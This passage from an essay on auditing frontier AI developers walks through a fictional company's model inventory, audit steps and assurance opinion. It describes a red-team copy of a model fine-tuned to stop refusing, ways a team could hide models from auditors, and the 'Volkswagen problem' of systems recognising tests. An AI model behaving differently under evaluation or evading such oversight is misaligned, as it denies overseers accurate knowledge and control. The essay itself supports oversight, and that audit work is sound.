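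A developer has to specify which descendants of a model it will test, protect or monitor, because proof of descent doesn't determine whether a commitment covers them. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while leaving its ancestry obvious, so the original model's safety results might no longer hold. A promise to run classifiers may be impossible to keep for a copy on someone else's computer. The legal rules on modified models don't settle whether a commitment still applies after every kind of change either. Once the developer has specified which descendants it covers, a fingerprint can help show whether a particular model is one of them.

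## An inventory and audit statement for an example developer

A developer that has decided which descendants of a model its commitments cover still has to list them, and someone has to check the list. This section illustrates both steps with a fictional developer, Quillbrook. Its model Heron, its auditor and all the hashes are also fictional. Quillbrook holds three checkpoints, runs nine deployments for four access tiers, and keeps five signing keys. Its inventory has one omission for the audit to find.

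The design borrows from accounting, where auditors have long had to look for things missing from the books, and from recent proposals for AI. The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which the nonprofit institute AVERI published at its launch in January 2026. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), some people already read the EU's AI rules as implying a need for something close to independent auditors.

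### Quillbrook's inventory

Quillbrook trained checkpoint A from scratch and then trained it further to produce B. Checkpoint C is a new model that only Quillbrook's staff use. The company converted B from BF16 to FP8 to save memory, so it has three checkpoints but four sets of weight files.

The public gets Heron with every classifier switched on. The cybersecurity classifier is less strict for business customers and switched off for vetted security testers. Staff use the models without classifiers, but Quillbrook logs their requests.

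| No. | Weight hash | Parent | Format | Config. hash | Tier | First and last day served | Evaluation | Commitments | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4f1c09 (A) | None | BF16 | 83e2 | Public | 12 Nov 2025 – 14 Apr 2026 | E1 | T, F, W | K1 |
| 2 | 4f1c09 (A) | None | BF16 | d07a | Business | 12 Nov 2025 – 30 Apr 2026 | E1 | T, F, W | K1 |
| 3 | 4f1c09 (A) | None | BF16 | 5b96 | Staff | 20 Oct 2025 – 30 Apr 2026 | E1 | T, L, W | K3 |
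| 4 | b27e5d (B) | A | BF16 | 3ca1 | Public | 14 Apr – 8 May 2026 | E2 | T, F, W | K1 |
| 5 | 90ad13 (B) | B | FP8 | e81f | Public | 8 May 2026 – still running | E3 | T, F, W | K1 |
| 6 | b27e5d (B) | A | BF16 | 6d40 | Business | 14 Apr 2026 – still running | E2 | T, F, W | K1 |
| 7 | b27e5d (B) | A | BF16 | 17bc | Vetted testers | 20 Apr 2026 – still running | E2 | T, F, L, W | K2 |
| 8 | b27e5d (B) | A | BF16 | f259 | Staff | 2 Mar 2026 – still running | E2 | T, L, W | K3 |
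| 9 | e6603b (C) | None | BF16 | a938 | Staff | 1 Jun 2026 – still running | E4 | T, L, W | K3 |

The hashes in the table are shortened. The letters stand for Quillbrook's promises to test a model before its first day of service (T), to screen requests with the tier's classifiers (F), to log every request (L) and to protect the weights from theft (W). E1 to E4 are evaluation reports. E3 is a shorter repeat of E2 on the FP8 files. Keys K1 to K3 are for approving deployments, K4 is for signing the evaluation reports, and K5 is for signing the inventory.

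### Defining what the audit covers

The auditor and Quillbrook must first agree on criteria for what belongs on the list. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The people who rely on the report must also be able to see the criteria, so Quillbrook can't use a private definition of "deployment".

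Quillbrook publishes these criteria:

- A deployment is any combination of weights, configuration and tier that answered at least one request from a customer or a member of staff.
- Two copies count as the same weights only if their hashes match.
- The audit covers 1 January to 30 June 2026.
- Every deployment needs an evaluation that Quillbrook completed before the first day of service.

Whether something counts as a deployment depends on what happened, not on what Quillbrook intended. DigiCert went wrong partly by omitting from its list certificates that it did not plan to use for a certain purpose.

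The IAASB standard counts omissions as misstatements, so the inventory can be materially wrong even if every row in it is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls one version of this problem "portfolio blindness", in which an audit examines a company's most visible system and readers take the result to represent the whole company. The paper lists systems that auditors may miss, including preview builds for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.

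### Searching storage and serving logs

The auditor starts from the places where Quillbrook keeps weights, because starting from product names would lead only to the six deployments that outsiders can use. Invoices from the finance department show seven storage systems, including one attached to a research cluster that the product team never uses. On each system, the auditor runs a program that finds weight files, hashes their tensors and groups identical copies.

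The program finds five sets of weights, but the inventory lists only four. If S is the set of weight hashes in storage and L is the set in the inventory, then

S \ L = {5c77f2}.

The extra files are on the research cluster. Most of their tensors match those of checkpoint B, so they are probably a partly fine-tuned copy of it.

The auditor can't tell from storage whether anyone used the copy, so it checks the serving logs, in which each machine records the weights and configuration it loads. These logs are Quillbrook's own records and could be incomplete. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard from the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information a company produces, or to test the controls over it. Quillbrook's auditor compares the 1,200 machines in the purchase records with the machines that sent logs, and the number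 of tokens billed each day with the number in the logs. A shortfall in either comparison would suggest that some servers' logs were missing, but the auditor finds none.

The logs contain 180,000 records of a machine loading a model. They include ten combinations of weights, configuration and tier, nine of which match the inventory. The tenth is the copy with hash 5c77f2, which 38 staff members used from 16 March to 7 April.

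Billing identifiers would not have revealed it, because staff don't pay for their requests, but the identifiers still help with the other tiers. If Quillbrook had fine-tuned a model for one customer and forgotten to list it, the customer's bill would probably have contained an identifier that matched no row. The identifier "heron-latest" referred to deployment 1 until 14 April, then to deployment 4, and from 8 May to deployment 5.

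Quillbrook's red team, which attacks the company's models to find weaknesses, had trained the copy to stop refusing requests so that it could measure what B could do if its refusals failed. Building the copy was sensible, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors have access to versions without safeguards for the same reason. The copy was missing from the inventory because Quillbrook drew up the list from its release system, and the red team never released the copy.

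The storage search found the variant only because the red team had kept the files. If the team had deleted them on 7 April, the auditor would have learned of the variant from the logs. If the logs had been missing too, the auditor would have had to rely on backups, interviews or compute accounting, which tracks what a company used its processors for.

Compute accounting is good at revealing large training runs but not small ones. Suppose Quillbrook trained A on 15 trillion tokens and the red team trained its variant on 30 million, using about the same compute per token. Training the variant would have taken 0.0002% of the compute used to train A. If Quillbrook could account for all but 1% of the compute used to train A, the unexplained part would still have been enough to train 5,000 such variants.

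### What a random sample can find

A larger developer might have thousands of deployments, especially if it fine-tunes models for individual customers, and its auditor might want to check only some of them. If a share p of all deployments is unlisted and the auditor picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one unlisted deployment is about

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

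The formula works only if the auditor draws the sample from a complete population. Every row in the developer's inventory is a listed item, so checking 300 rows, or even all of them, can't reveal an omission. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on audit sampling, explains that an auditor can't detect items omitted from an account by sampling the recorded ones. It suggests looking for unrecorded sales by sampling shipping documents, which can show that goods left the warehouse even if nobody entered the sale. Quillbrook's auditor can use serving logs in the same way.

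A sample can also easily miss rare items. The red team's variant accounts for 60 of the 180,000 loading records, or one in 3,000. A random sample of 300 records would have only about a 10% chance of including it, and the auditor would need about 9,000 records for a 95% chance. A program can compare all 180,000 hashes with the inventory instead, so the auditor has no good reason to sample them.

Sampling is more useful for checks that a person has to make, such as reading the forms that business customers filled in to get their accounts. For these, a PCAOB standard gives 5% and 10% as examples of tolerable error rates, depending on the other evidence the auditor expects to have. Such rates make little sense for the inventory, because 5% of ten deployments is less than one deployment, and a single model without refusals could pose more risk than all the others. Under the same standard, auditors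 must examine an item individually when they can't justify the risk of missing it in a sample, and every deployment of a frontier model probably qualifies.

### Checking evaluations, tiers and keys

The auditor next checks that Quillbrook ran each evaluation on the weights it is cited for. Every report signed with K4 includes the hash of the files Quillbrook tested. E1 matches A, E2 and E3 match the BF16 and FP8 files of B, and E4 matches C. Quillbrook completed each evaluation before the relevant first day of service. The auditor also repeats part of E2, because a report with the right hash can still contain wrong results.

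No report contains the hash 5c77f2. Quillbrook argues that E2 covers the variant anyway, since training a model to stop refusing adds little to its knowledge. E2 may well cover the variant's abilities, but its results on refusals clearly don't apply to a model trained not to refuse. Also, nobody at Quillbrook had made this argument before staff began using the variant.

To test the access tiers, the auditor compares the accounts that reached deployment 7, the one for vetted testers, with Quillbrook's list of approved organisations, then tries to reach the same deployment from an ordinary public account. The auditor also sends each tier requests that its classifiers should block, because checking access lists doesn't establish that authorised users have the right safeguards. For example, Anthropic left its bioweapons classifiers off for eleven months on platforms used by authorised contractors.

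For each of the five keys, the auditor inspects the hardware that holds it, the list of people who can use it and the log of its signatures. The auditor also checks that nobody can use both K3 and K4, since someone with both could approve a model for staff and also sign the evaluation that the approval relies on. The logs show five approvals with K1, one with K2 and three with K3, exactly one for each row of the inventory.

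This perfect match is misleading because the red team never asked for a signature and the research cluster loads unsigned weights. An auditor who inspected only the keys would have found nothing wrong. Quillbrook agrees to make every machine refuse weights that lack an approval. This requirement would have forced the red team to get one, which would have created a record.

### The management's assertion and the auditor's opinion

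Quillbrook adds the variant to its inventory as deployment 10, with "none" in the columns for the evaluation and the approving key. Its managers then sign an assertion:

> Quillbrook's inventory of 30 June 2026, as corrected, lists all model weights that Quillbrook stored and all deployments that it ran from 1 January to 30 June 2026. Each deployment used the weights and configuration in its row. Quillbrook completed an evaluation of each deployment before its first day of service, except for deployment 10, a version of checkpoint B trained not to refuse requests. From 16 March to 7 April, 38 staff members used deployment 10 without Quillbrook having evaluated it.

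Under the IAASB standard, the managers must also confirm in writing that they have given the auditor all the relevant information they know of. They sign this statement as close as practicable to the date of the auditor's report, so it takes account of what the audit found. If they had signed it before the storage search, they could have left out the variant without being dishonest.

The standard distinguishes two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance requires more work and leads to a positive opinion that something is correct. Limited assurance leads to a weaker statement that the auditor found no reason to think it is wrong. An auditor can use different levels for different parts of the same report, which suits an inventory because it is easier to confirm the rows than to show that none are missing. The main part of the report on Quillbrook might read:

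> We examined Quillbrook's corrected inventory for 1 January to 30 June 2026 against its published criteria. In our opinion, the inventory correctly describes the ten deployments in all material respects, and Quillbrook evaluated all of them except deployment 10 before use. We give reasonable assurance on these points. We give only limited assurance that the inventory is complete. We searched seven storage systems and the logs of 1,200 machines. Based on this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the corrected inventory omits any weights or deployments. We did not examine removable drives, employees' own devices, copies that other companies hold, or Quillbrook's compute records. We did not judge whether the evaluations were good enough or whether Heron is safe.

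A full report would also summarise the auditor's work, explain why limited assurance is substantially weaker than reasonable assurance, describe the auditor's independence rules, and carry a date and signature. *Frontier AI Auditing* would also have the report give the reason for each exclusion and recommend fixes for any problems.

The words "except for" make this a qualified opinion. Quillbrook might object that it has already admitted the problem, so its assertion is true and deserves a clean opinion. The standard allows the auditor to give a clean opinion and draw attention to the problem in a separate paragraph, but only if the terms of the audit require an opinion on management's statement. Otherwise the auditor gives an opinion on the underlying facts, and the problem affects that opinion. An opinion on the underlying facts seems better for safety commitments, because many readers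 will check only whether the opinion is clean.

If Quillbrook had refused to let the auditor search the research cluster, the auditor could not have just added the cluster to the exclusions. When an auditor can't get enough evidence, the standard requires the auditor to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw from the work. The exclusions in the example are acceptable only if Quillbrook and the auditor agreed on them in advance and readers can still learn something useful from what isn't excluded.

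### Committing to an unreleased model

Quillbrook wants to publish its inventory without revealing checkpoint C to competitors. It can replace row 9 with a salted hash,

q = SHA-256(r ‖ row 9),

where r is a long random number called a salt, and ‖ means that the program joins the two pieces of text before hashing them. Quillbrook publishes q and shows r and the row to the auditor, who repeats the calculation. When it releases C, it publishes r and the row so that anyone can do the same. If Quillbrook had changed even a date in the meantime, the result would no longer match q.

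The salt stops people from guessing the contents. Suppose Quillbrook hashed only the checkpoint's letter, the tier and the first day of service. With three letters, four tiers and 181 days in the half-year, there would be only 2,172 possibilities, which a laptop could try in less than a second. Including the weight hash makes guessing impractical for most outsiders, but not for someone who has obtained a copy of the weights. A new salt for each report also prevents readers from telling whether a hidden model is the same one as in the previous report.

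The published value proves that Quillbrook chose the row's contents in advance, but not that they are true, so the auditor still has to check them. Quillbrook could also publish values for two versions of the row and later reveal the more flattering one. The auditor can prevent this by reporting how many hidden rows there are and confirming that each has exactly one value. Competitors would then learn how many models or deployments Quillbrook was keeping secret, but that seems reasonable in exchange for being able to check the list later. Quillbrook should also promise to reveal each row by a set date, since a company could otherwise keep an embarrassing one hidden forever.

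The unredacted inventory would go to fewer people. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full audit report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair.

### Cost and daily changes

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for AI companies. The lowest is a review of one system that usually lasts a few weeks, relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor, and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The next takes months, includes staff interviews and internal records, and might cost $1 million or more. The two highest involve continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. The paper describes these figures as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

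Quillbrook's audit is closest to the second level, although it addresses a narrower question. Later audits should cost less because the programs that search storage and compare logs can run again with few changes.

A bigger practical problem is that an inventory goes out of date quickly. If Quillbrook edited its public system prompt once every weekday, it would produce 129 configuration hashes in six months for that service alone. A list with a row for each would be accurate but almost unreadable. Quillbrook could instead log small wording changes under the existing row and create a new row only when it changes the weights, classifiers, tools or tier. The auditor would then have to check that Quillbrook had not recorded an important change as a small one.

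*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests "live certification", in which each conclusion comes with the conditions it depends on and is no longer certified when they change. For Quillbrook, a program could compare every model a server loads with the inventory. If the server loaded a combination that wasn't in the inventory, the public page would mark the opinion as out of date until someone reviewed the change. It is difficult to decide which changes are material, and the paper acknowledges that there is no consensus on this yet.

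An internal audit team could run these comparisons between the outside auditor's visits. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends different schedules for different subjects. Findings about a model's behaviour become outdated fastest, while those about who makes decisions last longest. Yearly audits are therefore best suited to governance and stable controls. According to the same paper, major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so several could be released before the next yearly audit.

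Internal auditors report to the board and can see sensitive files without sending them outside the company, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. This could work well for Quillbrook's daily checks if the independent auditor tests them and still signs the yearly opinion.

### False comfort and deliberate concealment

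Readers might take a clean opinion on an inventory to mean that the models are safe, when it only means that the list is correct. The evaluations could still be poor and the classifiers easy to evade. A company with good paperwork can also have bad practices. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents but left known security flaws unpatched. Stating the exclusions next to the opinion helps, but a company's press release might leave them out.

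Quillbrook's variant was also easier for the audit to find because nobody had tried to hide it. A team that wanted to conceal a model could encrypt the files, delete the logs or rent servers through another company. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making safety evaluations proof against deception. Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

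The second level of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* can't rule out undisclosed training runs or "shadow" systems. Only the highest level is meant to detect small hidden runs and systems with their safeguards removed, and the paper considered that level infeasible in January 2026. The methods proposed for the highest level include tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several mutually independent audit teams.

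The paper also suggests paying rewards to whistleblowers. This may be the most practical protection for a company like Quillbrook, where 38 people knew about the unlisted model and any of them could have told the auditor.
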